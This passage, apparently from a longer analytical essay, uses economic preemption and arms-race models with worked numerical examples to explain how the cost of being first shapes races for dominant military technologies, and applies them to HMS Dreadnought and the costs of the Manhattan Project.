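# How the cost of being first affects whether states race for a dominant military technology

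## What it costs to be first, and how that cost falls

The first state to acquire a new military technology usually pays far more for it than later states do. It pays for the failed approaches as well as the one that works, and it does so when the supporting science and industry are least developed. Ten or twenty years later, a rival may get much the same capability for a fraction of the money.

For most weapons, the cost of being first is a budgeting question. It becomes a strategic one when a technology might give its owner a *decisive military advantage*, meaning an advantage large enough to let one state defeat or disarm its rivals with acceptable losses. A high cost should discourage states from trying to get such a technology first, but each state also has to consider what happens if a rival gets it first. Governments have bought some of these technologies at almost any cost, while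 nobody funded others that informed people expected governments to race for.

Economists have studied a related problem since the 1960s: how competing firms time costly innovations. Political scientists have built their own models of arms races. Much of the economic work starts from a *cost curve*, which plots the cost of reaching a given technology against the date a state reaches it. The curve normally slopes downward. Its shape affects whether anyone competes and how long the *lead* is, meaning the time between the first state's success and the next state's.

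### Three reasons why early costs more

The *cost of haste* is the extra money a state spends to finish sooner. M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer, economists who published a study of American weapons development in 1962, described three ways to speed up a programme. It can assign more skilled people to the work, though each addition helps less than the one before. It can begin a step before the test results from the previous step are in, and accept some wasted work. Or it can pursue several methods at once, in the hope that one succeeds early.

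Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, revisits this work and a numerical example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will work. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 a prototype turns out to be a good design, needing another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building one prototype has an expected cost of $90 million and an expected time of 58 months. Building two and carrying the better one forward lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. Each further prototype saves time but raises the expected cost. On Nelson's assumptions, a third costs about $0.65 million for each month it saves, a fourth about $2.2 million and a fifth about $4.8 million. Scherer adds a slower alternative,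 in which the air force builds one prototype, drops it if it disappoints and starts another, up to three in all. This lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but lengthens the expected time to 65.7 months.

The extra cost of speed grows when a planner wants to be nearly certain of success. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, compared trying every method at once with spreading the same methods over 25 periods and stopping at the first success. For a 99 per cent chance of success, trying everything at once costs about 4.3 times as much on average. For an 80 per cent chance the ratio is about 2, and for an even chance about 1.4. A *crash programme*, a project run at much higher cost and waste to gain speed, therefore costs most when its sponsors feel it must succeed. The best-known case is the American atomic bomb project, which began with five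 methods of producing fissile material.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile development, disagreed, insisting at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. He had a point about slow programmes. A laboratory must pay its overheads every month, whatever it produces, which is why Peck and Scherer's curve turns upward again at the slow end. Nelson's second prototype also fits Schriever's view. His objection is much weaker for a programme that is already moving as fast as it can.

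The *saving from waiting* is the fall in cost that everyone gets without effort as general science and industry advance. It can delay the adoption of even a plainly superior technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the economic models, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking dating from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity in 1968, and for 80 per cent by 1980. One explanation in the literature is that steelmakers were waiting for the furnace to improve.

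The *follower's saving* is the part of the cost that a later state avoids because the leader has shown what works or because knowledge leaked. It depends partly on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from the leader to others by publication, trade, spying, hiring or copying. Even without a leak, if the main doubt was whether the technology could work, a successful test removes that doubt for everyone who hears of it.

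How long the leader stays ahead depends partly on why being first was expensive. Money spent on haste only brings the technology sooner, and a rival willing to arrive three years later doesn't have to spend it. If the price is high because industry is not ready, every state faces it, and the leader has some protection until industry catches up. But if most of the money went on finding out which method works, the leader's success shows rivals the answer, and they no longer have to pay to find it. A high early price discourages a state from starting, but it also keeps rivals away for a while if the state goes ahead. If that price falls quickly, waiting becomes more attractive and any lead from going first is shorter.

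### Racing for a price that falls

*Preemption* means moving earlier than one would like to keep a rival from moving first. The standard model comes from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) still treats it as canonical. In this model, two rivals can each buy a technology once, at a date of their choosing, and the price falls over time. Each sees immediately when the other buys, and neither can commit to a date in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole modeled firms, but their reasoning also applies to two states.

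Let the price at date t be

c(t) = c0·e^(−kt)

where c0 is the price today and k is the rate at which it falls. The interest rate is r. A state that has the technology alone gets a benefit of M a year, and once both have it each gets D a year, with M larger than D. A state without the technology gets nothing and, for the moment, suffers nothing either.

It is easiest to begin with the follower. By waiting one more year it saves the interest on the price, rc, and the fall in the price, kc, and it forgoes D. It should therefore move when

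(r + k)c = D.

T denotes that date. A state that is sure no other will move first faces the same choice, except that by waiting it forgoes M instead of D, so it waits until (r + k)c = M. Because M exceeds D, it moves earlier than the follower and pays more.

Now take away the assurance. In today's money, a state that leads at date t can expect

L(t) = (M/r)(e^(−rt) − e^(−rT)) + (D/r)e^(−rT) − c(t)e^(−rt)

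and a state that follows at T can expect

F = (D/r)e^(−rT) − c(T)e^(−rT).

If leading at the ideal date is worth more than following, each rival would like to be the one who leads. Suppose one of them plans to move at that date. The other does better by moving slightly sooner, which gives the first a reason to move slightly sooner still. Hoppe describes how the argument runs backward until it reaches the date at which L and F are equal. There the advantage of leading has gone, and nobody gains by going earlier. In terms of the formulas, the value of the years alone just equals the extra price of getting them:

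(M/r)(e^(−rt) − e^(−rT)) = c(t)e^(−rt) − c(T)e^(−rT).

When two rivals are identical, chance determines which goes first. The original proof relied on an unusual way of describing random choices in continuous time. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, showed that the same outcome appears when the rivals decide at regular intervals and those intervals shrink toward zero, so the result does not depend on the original method.

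Suppose the technology costs 100 today (in billions of dollars, say), the price halves every two years, the interest rate is 5 per cent, M is 10 and D is 4. A state that does not fear being beaten to the technology acquires it after about 4.0 years and pays 25. When there is such a threat, the first state acquires it after about 2.1 years and pays 49, and the second acquires it after about 6.6 years and pays 10. Fear of coming second therefore nearly doubles what the first state pays and brings the technology into existence almost two years earlier.

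The leader ends up no better off than the follower. If its first place were assured, the technology would be worth about 57 to it, net of the price. When a rival threatens to move first, the technology is worth about 50 to the leader, the same as to the follower. The leader loses the other 7 by moving early. In Jennifer Reinganum's earlier model, from 1981, the rivals commit to dates in advance, and the first mover keeps its advantage. States seldom have a way to make such a commitment.

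In this model, a higher starting price only delays the race. If the technology cost 200 today instead of 100, every date would come two years later, because the price takes two years to halve. The leader would still pay 49 and have the same lead. The same is not true of changes in how fast the price falls.

| Price halves every | First mover, no threat | First mover, under threat | Follower | Lead under threat |
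|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.6 years, pays 45 | 1.1 years, pays 83 | 9.9 years, pays 18 | 8.8 years |
| 2 years | 4.0 years, pays 25 | 2.1 years, pays 49 | 6.6 years, pays 10 | 4.5 years |
| 1 year | 2.9 years, pays 13 | 1.9 years, pays 27 | 4.2 years, pays 5 | 2.3 years |

When the price falls slowly, the follower stays out for a long time, so the lead is worth having and rivals will spend heavily to get it. When the price falls quickly, the lead is short and the leader spends much less on it. A technology that stays expensive can therefore provoke a more wasteful race than one that soon becomes cheap, provided somebody can afford the entry price.

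The formulas combine the cost of haste and the saving from waiting in a single curve, but they leave out the follower's saving. If the price halves every two years as before, but the follower gets a 20 per cent discount once the leader has succeeded, the follower moves sooner, at about 6.0 years. The threatened leader now has less to gain, so it waits until about 2.8 years and pays 38. Once the discount passes roughly 29 per cent, following is worth more than leading at every date, so each state would rather the other went first, and neither moves before about year 4. Economists call this a waiting game, and Hoppe's survey reports several models in which knowledge spilling over from the first adopter produces one.

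Hoppe found few empirical studies directly linked to the theory, so it is hard to establish how often firms behave this way. The best evidence for preemption comes from American newspapers in the 1960s, where David Genesove found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its only local rival had closed. Work on machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis examined 50 markets for new products and found that almost half the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. The model is a good guide to what a rational rival would fear, but it is less reliable for predicting what rivals do.

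### When falling behind hurts

A state that falls behind in weapons remains exposed to whoever is ahead, whereas a firm that loses a race can close the product line. To model this exposure, suppose that a state without the technology loses 5 a year for as long as its rival has it. As before, the price halves every two years.

The follower would now gain 9 a year by catching up, so it moves when (r + k)c = 9, at about 4.3 years and a price of 23. One possible outcome of the harsher penalty is a fiercer race, in which the first mover goes at about 1.6 years and pays 57.5, and the technology ends up worth about 35 to each side.

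But both states may instead wait, because a rival's quick reply leaves little to gain from going first. A state that buys at its preferred date of 4.0 years has the technology to itself for less than four months, and the whole venture is worth about 46 to it. If both wait until 6.6 years and buy together, each pays 10 and the technology is worth about 50 to each, so neither gains by buying earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole proved the general result that when the gain from preemption is small enough, late adoption by both is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. In the example, any joint date between about 4.3 and 6.6 years is an equilibrium, and the latest is the best for both.

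Racing is also still an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to jump, jumping is sensible, and together they spend 80 on something they could have had for 20. Given these costs, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects and on whether it can see a move quickly and answer it. That may be why a leader sometimes prefers to leave a finished technology unused, a possibility that Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore have modelled for naval rivals.

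*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that can build weapons in each period, keep what they have built, and attack at any time. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so m measures how large an advantage must be to be decisive. The rivals stop building at the first level where neither could reach that ratio with one unanswered round of building. They stop after two rounds if an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and after one if it needs three to one. As m falls toward 1, they build for more rounds before stopping, and at m = 1 they never stop. Peace at a given level of arms thus depends on how much one side can build before the other notices and responds, as joint waiting does in the preemption model.

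### How military races differ from commercial ones

Much of the early theory of research races concerned patents, where the winner takes everything. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a firm with any head start, however small, can drive its rivals out, because they expect to lose and so don't spend. Competition survives only if the firm behind can leapfrog into first place.

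*Military Technology Races* (1999), by the political scientist Vally Koubi, applies the multistage race to states. Each state works through several stages of research toward a new weapon and sets its spending according to its own position and its rival's. A state that falls behind, unlike a firm in a patent race, has good reason to keep spending, because giving up would leave it facing a better-armed opponent. Pulling ahead therefore may not end the contest between states, though it can between firms.

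How spending changes near the end of a race is less clear, even in theory. *Resource Allocation in an Asymmetric Technology Race with Temporary Advantages* (Golany, Kress and colleagues, 2011) reviews two models of commercial races that reach opposite results. In one, investment in a winner-takes-all race should, under some conditions, rise steadily as the project advances. In the other, where competitors do not know who else is competing or how much progress they have made, investment can decline over time.

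Golany and colleagues' own model is of military contests, and they reject the assumption that the winner takes everything. The side that gets there first does damage, or escapes it, only until the other side fields an answer. Their examples are small in scale: roadside bombs and the devices that defeat them, anti-tank missiles and armour, radar and jamming. Suppose the enemy's weapon is already in use and does damage d a year. A dollar spent on a countermeasure raises the rate at which one is likely to arrive by a, and a countermeasure might also turn up from other people's work at a rate b. The best budget, where the defender has enough money, is

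x = √(d/a) − b/a.

Without outside help, the defender's spending grows with the square root of the damage, so a weapon four times as harmful justifies a budget twice as large. Free help, b, reduces the budget one for one, and once b reaches √(da) the defender should spend nothing and wait. This is the same kind of saving the follower makes. As long as the defender still spends something, outside help only saves it money and does not bring the countermeasure any sooner.

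It is harder to judge how far the assumption of a temporary advantage fits a dominant technology, and the price states would pay to be first depends heavily on it. In the worked example without the penalty for being behind, the threatened leader pays 49 when the follower can always catch up. If the first state could instead use its lead to shut the rival out for good, it would collect 10 a year for ever, which is worth 200 at 5 per cent interest, and rivals would compete until the price they paid was 200. At a price of 100, both would try to buy today. If the loser also went on losing 5 a year for ever, the price they competed up to would rise to 300. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, find more generally that competition eliminates the entire gain when rivals are alike and the winner takes everything.

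The belief that a lead would be decisive can therefore make a state willing to pay at least four times as much, with no change in the technology or its cost. But a decisive advantage in Fearon's sense is a ratio of forces, and a lead in time produces one only if the state can build the weapons, deploy them and be ready to use or threaten them before the rival catches up. A two-year lead is therefore worth little if the arsenal takes five years to build.

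### What the models leave out

Everything so far assumes that the technology works. Hoppe's model drops that assumption. The innovation succeeds only with a certain probability, and everyone learns whether it works when the first adopter tries it. The leader therefore has to pay before knowing the result, while the follower pays only if the technology works. With the figures of the basic example, the rivals race when the probability of success is above about 71 per cent and wait for each other when it is lower. Many military technologies have looked much less promising than that when a government had to decide whether to spend large sums on them, so if the model is right, we should expect long periods in which nobody moves. A state might still go ahead at much lower odds if it believed strongly enough that the technology would give it a decisive advantage.

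The models also assume that each side can observe the other, but a government may not know what its rival has achieved, or even whether it is trying. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) combines this uncertainty with doubt about whether a technology can work. Each side spends resources to find out, but sees neither the other's findings nor its decision to go ahead. Each must then weigh the benefit of going first against the risk of being wrong, and it cannot treat the rival's silence as evidence that the technology won't work.

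Concealment particularly undermines the hopeful outcome in which both sides wait. In the example with the penalty, each gets about 50 by keeping to the joint date of 6.6 years. A state that could hide its success for a year would get about 54 by moving secretly at 5.6 years. Even a shorter period of secrecy would give it some reason to cheat. (This assumes that a hidden weapon is useful while hidden, which is truer of a means of surprise attack than of a deterrent.) The same mechanism appears in recent models of AI races, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a longer delay before rivals can observe progress makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown.

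More openness does not always help. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that rules pushing all competitors to disclose more can backfire, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that faster detection can tempt each side to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Uncertainty about a rival can also delay adoption. Kenneth Hendricks showed that when each firm is unsure whether its rival can innovate at all, the first adoption comes later than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model and the leader keeps part of its advantage. Much depends on whether a government that lacks information about its rival assumes that rival is strong or weak.

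These models leave out domestic politics. They treat the state as a single buyer that knows what the technology is worth and has the money. In a real government, people dispute the figure for M. Scientists may put it high because they want the project, an armed service may put it low because the new weapon threatens an old one, and a legislature has other uses for the funds. Unless a visible rival gives them a separate argument, advocates have to win on their estimate of M alone. In the worked example, an official who puts the benefit at 10 a year would buy the technology in year 4 for 25, while a colleague who uses the same cost curve but puts the benefit at 2 would wait until the middle of year 9 and pay 5.

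## HMS Dreadnought and the British practice of waiting for rivals to build

Unlike the two states in the preemption model, which begin with nothing, Britain in 1900 already had the largest navy in the world. Its official policy since 1889 had been the two-power standard, which required a fleet at least equal to the next two largest combined. A new type of warship could make much of that fleet obsolete, so the cost of being first included the lost value of ships Britain already owned. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, therefore generally let other countries move first.

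Sir Baldwin Walker, the official responsible for warship design, put the policy in writing in 1858. He argued that because Britain had such a large fleet, it should not introduce a costly new type of warship until a foreign power forced it to. France had just begun *Gloire*, the first ocean-going armoured warship, with iron plates over a wooden hull. Britain replied with *Warrior*, which was bigger, faster and built of iron. *Warrior* entered service in 1861, about a year after the French ship, and by the end of the decade Britain had the stronger armoured fleet.

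Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head from 1904 to 1910, had a bolder version of this policy, which he called "plunging". In a 1912 letter to Winston Churchill, by then the navy's political head, he wrote that Britain should delay each new ship until its rivals had gone too far with theirs to change them, and then build to a much better design. Britain's money and fast shipyards would get its ship to sea at least as soon as the rival's.

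In January of that year Fisher (1912) also advised Churchill to build new ships instead of spending money on major repairs, because ships went out of date so quickly. He said he had once offered to arrange for the German naval attaché to steal plans, as long as they were more than a year old. By Fisher's account, the attaché paid £500 for documents that the British had left out on purpose. The story may have been exaggerated, but it is consistent with plunging, because a rival that built from old plans would have spent its money on an old design.

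### Why a leader might hold back

In 2011 Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore published a model of this kind of rivalry. Each state first chooses whether to innovate, which extends what it can build, or imitate, which brings it closer to what its rival has fielded. It then decides how much of its capacity to field. Whatever it fields makes it stronger now, but its rival can learn from it. A follower learns faster when the leader fields its best equipment than when the leader keeps that equipment as a design. Blanken and Lepore concluded that a patient leader with a long lead should hold technology back.

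A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader's present fleet gives it an advantage worth A a year. Fielding a new type would raise this to B, but only for the L years that the rival needs to copy it. After that both sides have the new type, the old ships count for little, and the leader's advantage falls to C. At an interest rate r, fielding the new type now is worth the same as a steady yearly advantage of

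B − (B − C)e^(−rL).

The leader should hold back if this is less than A. Suppose A is 6, B is 10 and C is 3, with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and a rival that needs three years to copy. Fielding the new type is then worth about 4 a year, so the leader does better to keep its old fleet and its advantage of 6. It should field the new type if the rival would need more than about 11 years to copy, or if it discounts the future at more than about 19 per cent a year, as a government might if it expected war soon. A small existing lead also favours fielding. If A were only 3.5, fielding would be the better choice as long as copying took more than about 18 months.

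Now suppose that the rival will develop the new type by itself, rather than by learning from the leader, and that the leader can then only match it. With the original figures, the leader should move now if it expects the rival to do this within about eight years. But if the leader can see the rival's ship under construction and still finish a better one first, it should wait, however soon the rival starts. It keeps its old advantage in the meantime and still gets its three years alone afterwards. Plunging therefore depends on good information about what rivals are building, and on shipyards that can respond in time.

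### Building the Dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* seems at first to break with the policy of waiting for rivals to build. Most battleships of the time carried four heavy guns and various smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and was the first battleship with steam turbines, which made it the fastest in the world. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard reference book, considered it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Figures for its cost range from £1.67 million to £1.79 million. The two ships of the previous class, the *Lord Nelsons*, cost roughly £1.6 million each, so even by the highest figure *Dreadnought* cost only about a tenth more.

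The price was modest partly because Britain had waited for some of the technology. Charles Parsons had demonstrated his turbine on a yacht in 1897, and the navy had then tried turbines in two destroyers. The ship was built quickly mainly because of preparation and long hours. Portsmouth Dockyard stockpiled material and began prefabricating parts in May 1905, five months before it laid the keel. Up to 3,000 men worked a 69-hour week instead of the usual 48, and *Dreadnought* seems to have had priority for guns and turrets. Much of the burden of building quickly therefore fell on the workers and on other ships.

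| First ships of the new type | Begun | In service | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* (Britain) | October 1905 | December 1906 | 14 months |
| *Bellerophon* (Britain) | December 1906 | February 1909 | 26 months |
| *Nassau* (Germany) | July 1907 | October 1909 | 26 months |
| *Michigan* (United States) | December 1906 | January 1910 | 37 months |

Britain's lead over the next country was therefore about 34 months. By the time Germany finished *Nassau*, Britain had four of the new battleships and three battlecruisers, which were faster, with similar guns and thinner armour. But the table also shows that *Dreadnought* was built exceptionally quickly. *Bellerophon*, Britain's second battleship of the type, took as long to build as Germany's first.

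Ross's 2010 article *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* suggests that Admiral Fisher hoped to shock rivals into hesitating over their own programmes. Germany did pause, beginning no battleships between 1905 and the summer of 1907, according to History of War's *Nassau class battleships*. Fisher was still boasting in 1919 that the ship had "completely paralysed" German building, according to a newspaper piece headed *"Breezy" Lord Fisher*. He said Germany had thought about it for 18 months and then faced the cost of a new Kiel Canal and of dredging its harbours.

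German designers were also changing their plans during the pause, so it was not all indecision. They had started work on the *Nassau* class in March 1904, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, dates the final design to 1906. It gives a price of about 37.5 million marks a ship, or roughly £1.8 million. Ships of the previous German class had cost about 24.5 million marks each. The new type therefore raised the price of a German battleship by about half, compared with a tenth in Britain. The German increase was larger partly because earlier German ships had been smaller.

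Germany saved almost nothing on its ships by building after Britain. The basic idea had been public since 1903, when the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for a British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. A successful British ship removed some doubt about whether the design would work, but Germany still had to pay for steel, guns and dockyard labour, which were the main expenses.

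### The case against building it

Fisher's critics objected that HMS Dreadnought devalued the rest of the British fleet. In 1897 Britain had 62 battleships built or under construction, 50 more than Germany. Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Fisher had in effect scrapped this fleet at the height of its strength. If only the new type counted, Germany could start again almost even with Britain.

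Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval building programme, saw the same opportunity. According to Military Wiki, he wanted Germany to build dreadnoughts too, partly because they offered a chance to break Britain's two-power standard.

The historian John Brooks made a more careful version of the criticism in 2007. He accepts that all-big-gun battleships may have been inevitable. But he argues, as Ross reports, that Britain could safely have made another small improvement to the older type and relied on its shipyards to respond if a foreign navy surprised it. That would have delayed the next round of building, and delay was in Britain's interest.

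Fisher replied that the change was coming anyway, and he had good evidence. An American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, had also published a design with a single size of heavy gun in 1903. Japan planned *Satsuma* as an all-big-gun ship and began building it five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, but a shortage of guns forced Japan to fit a mixture of sizes. The United States started designing its own all-big-gun ship in 1904.

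Germany, which became Britain's most important rival, is the harder case. In the spring of 1904 its designers favoured a ship with twelve 21-centimetre guns in addition to a main battery of 28-centimetre guns. Early in 1905 the German naval attaché in London reported that Britain was planning a new class of battleship, and by the autumn Tirpitz had decided to match it. So Germany might well have kept to a mixed armament for longer if Britain had done the same, at least until the American ships appeared.

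Fisher's argument shows that Britain would have needed such a ship before long, but not that it had to begin one in 1905. If the Admiralty had waited until the first American ships were under construction in December 1906, Britain would have had its own ship early in 1909, even building at the slower pace of *Bellerophon*. That was almost a year before *Michigan* entered service. Waiting would probably have preserved the value of the old fleet for another year or two, but Britain would have given up part of its 34-month lead and the early experience of operating the new type.

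Ross thinks Brooks focuses on the wrong ship. Fisher's main interest was the battlecruiser, and the navy's budget for 1905–06 provided for only one battleship and four armoured cruisers, later cut to three, which became the first battlecruisers. Ross argues that with such ships on order, there was no point in building more slow battleships with mixed guns. Fisher also believed that torpedoes and submarines were making it too dangerous to keep battleships in narrow waters. If he was right, Britain's superiority in older battleships was already losing its value, and holding back technology to protect that superiority made less sense. In the calculation above, Fisher would have chosen a much lower figure for A than his critics did.

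Fisher also had financial reasons to take this course. The South African war had been expensive and the government wanted to cut spending, and 1914-1918-Online's *Fisher, John Arbuthnot, Baron Fisher* describes his promise of a cheaper navy as irresistible to politicians. He scrapped obsolete ships and kept others in reserve with reduced crews. British naval spending fell from about £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million in 1907–08, so *Dreadnought* did not immediately lead to higher budgets.

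### What the race cost

The increases came later, once Germany had committed itself. The German navy law of 1906 brought the new types into a programme of three large ships a year, and a second law in 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Bönker argues that Britain hardly treated Germany as its main naval problem until then because its planners were still thinking about France and Russia. As late as December 1907, the Admiralty proposed building only one battleship and one armoured cruiser the following year.

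By 1913–14 Britain was spending nearly £49 million a year on its navy. German naval spending had risen since 1905 from about 230 million marks a year to about 470 million, or £23 million. Most of the British increase went on building and running a large modern fleet, and the extra tenth that Dreadnought cost was trivial by comparison. Ships also became more expensive. In December 1911 Fisher (1911) urged Churchill to build a battleship that could make 30 knots and carry eight 13.5-inch guns, which he said would cost £1.995 million and take two years to build. His price was probably optimistic, since he was trying to sell the idea.

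Britain could raise the money more easily than Germany. The Liberal government raised taxes in its "People's Budget" of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. The German government had much more trouble getting new taxes through its parliament, and it was also paying for the largest army in Europe. By 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army because the Russian army was growing. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started, but Britain refused.

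Tirpitz had aimed for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind built or under construction at the start of the war, and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent as many. Britain kept its lead, but paid considerably more for it each year than it had when *Dreadnought* was built.

In 1909 Britain came close to returning to a policy of waiting. The Admiralty had asked for at least six new battleships, and ministers were divided over the cost. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, proposed to begin four in the next financial year and add four more by the spring of 1910 if necessary. This plan was sensible if Britain could see what Germany was building and build faster, but by then many people in Britain doubted that it could do either. The naval attaché in Berlin had reported an extra German battleship, and some people suspected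 that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme. The extra ship was one due in 1909, and a Danzig shipbuilder had asked for the contract early to avoid laying off workers. Campaigners for more ships used the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain built all eight.

A leading naval power with fast shipyards can stay ahead more cheaply by waiting for rivals to build first. It preserves the value of its existing fleet and saves money by waiting as engines and guns improve. But this works only if it can tell what its rivals are building and respond in time. In 1909, an unfounded report was enough to upset the calculation. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, 2017) recommends that the United States deliberately slow parts of its military research to avoid encouraging dangerous rivals. This advice is easier to follow for battleships, which take years to build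 in large shipyards, than for a weapon that a rival could develop unseen in a laboratory.

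## The atomic bomb in the Second World War: five programmes, one full effort

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and he published the result almost at once. The following spring a French team reported that each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms. Any government with good physicists could now see that an enormously powerful bomb might be possible. During the Second World War the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into making one, but only the United States paid for the factories needed to produce it.

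In 1940 nobody knew whether any country could afford an atomic bomb, whereas the Admiralty could estimate the cost of a new battleship fairly well before ordering it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the war years as a kind of natural experiment, because five powers started from much the same published physics and made different choices.

### Two routes to a bomb

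When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a large enough lump of the right material, the number of splits grows exponentially and the lump explodes. The critical mass is the smallest lump that can sustain the reaction.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. Each pass enriches the uranium only a little, so the plant must repeat the step a great many times. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

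The other route starts in a nuclear reactor, which physicists then called a pile. Inside it, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it, which is much easier than separating two forms of uranium. But a plutonium bomb is harder to build. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, but plutonium starts reacting too early for that. A plutonium bomb has to crush a ball of plutonium inward with precisely shaped explosives, a technique called implosion.

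The cost of a uranium bomb therefore depended on how much uranium-235 it needed and how much each kilogram cost to separate, and both were unknown. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated a critical mass of 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would be enough and that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost about $20 million.

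This was still far too low. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the first uranium bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which was all the Americans had, so nobody tested the design before using it. Ord estimates that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times the MAUD figure. American estimates were only slightly better. In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million, and *Piles of piles* (2020) gives another early American estimate of $80–130 million.

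### What the United States paid

Ord calculates that the American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money, from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The total equalled about nine days of American war spending, and the United States spent nearly three times as much on clothing during the war.

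The government's official history, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, supports this. Its accounts, reproduced in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, total $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. That total covers four more months than Ord's but excludes $76 million that the air force spent on adapting bombers and training crews. Brookings also gives a figure to August 1945 in 1996 dollars, which converts to about $1.75 billion in the dollars of the time, or $1.83 billion with the air force's costs. The Department of Energy puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, which may include some later costs.

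| Where the money went, to December 1945 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge (K-25) | 512 |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge (Y-12) | 478 |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge (S-50) | 16 |
| Other costs at Oak Ridge | 183 |
| Plutonium plant, Hanford | 390 |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 |
| Los Alamos bomb laboratory | 74 |
| Research and development | 70 |
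| Government overhead | 37 |
| Heavy water plants | 27 |
| Total | 1,890 |

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received only 4 per cent of the money. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, reports that about 73 per cent of the total went on building plants and the rest on running them. He concludes that the bomb was more an industrial production project than a research project. A country could not test the approach with a small investment, because most of the cost came before a plant had produced enough material for one bomb.

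The spending was also uneven over time. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. It spent $15 million in the roughly three years up to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. At the peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people.

### Paying for several methods at once

In May 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked for recommendations on every approach to the bomb, regardless of cost. There were four ways to make the bomb's fissile material. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method bent a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, so that the lighter ones curved more sharply. The centrifuge spun the gas at high speed, and the pile made plutonium. The scientists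 could not tell which would work best and recommended pursuing all four.

They also overlapped steps that engineers normally take in order. In November 1942 the committee overseeing the project decided to skip pilot plants for gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the pile, and go straight to full scale. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium production facilities on 1 December, the day before the physicist Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction.

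According to the Department of Energy's history, builders broke ground on the electromagnetic plant in February 1943, while the designers were still changing the equipment. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. When the first unit started up that autumn, its tanks leaked and its magnet coils shorted out, and in December Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second unit did little better. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

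Gaseous diffusion was in worse trouble. Contractors were putting up a plant half a mile long before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier for it. In the summer of 1943 Groves's team gave up on fully enriching uranium there and decided to double the electromagnetic plant, which would complete the enrichment. A year later it added thermal diffusion, which used columns of hot and cold pipes. The project's leaders had passed over this simple method in 1940 and again in 1942. Groves gave the contractor 90 days to get 2,142 columns running. The plant cost only $16 million, and its slightly enriched uranium became feed for the other plants.

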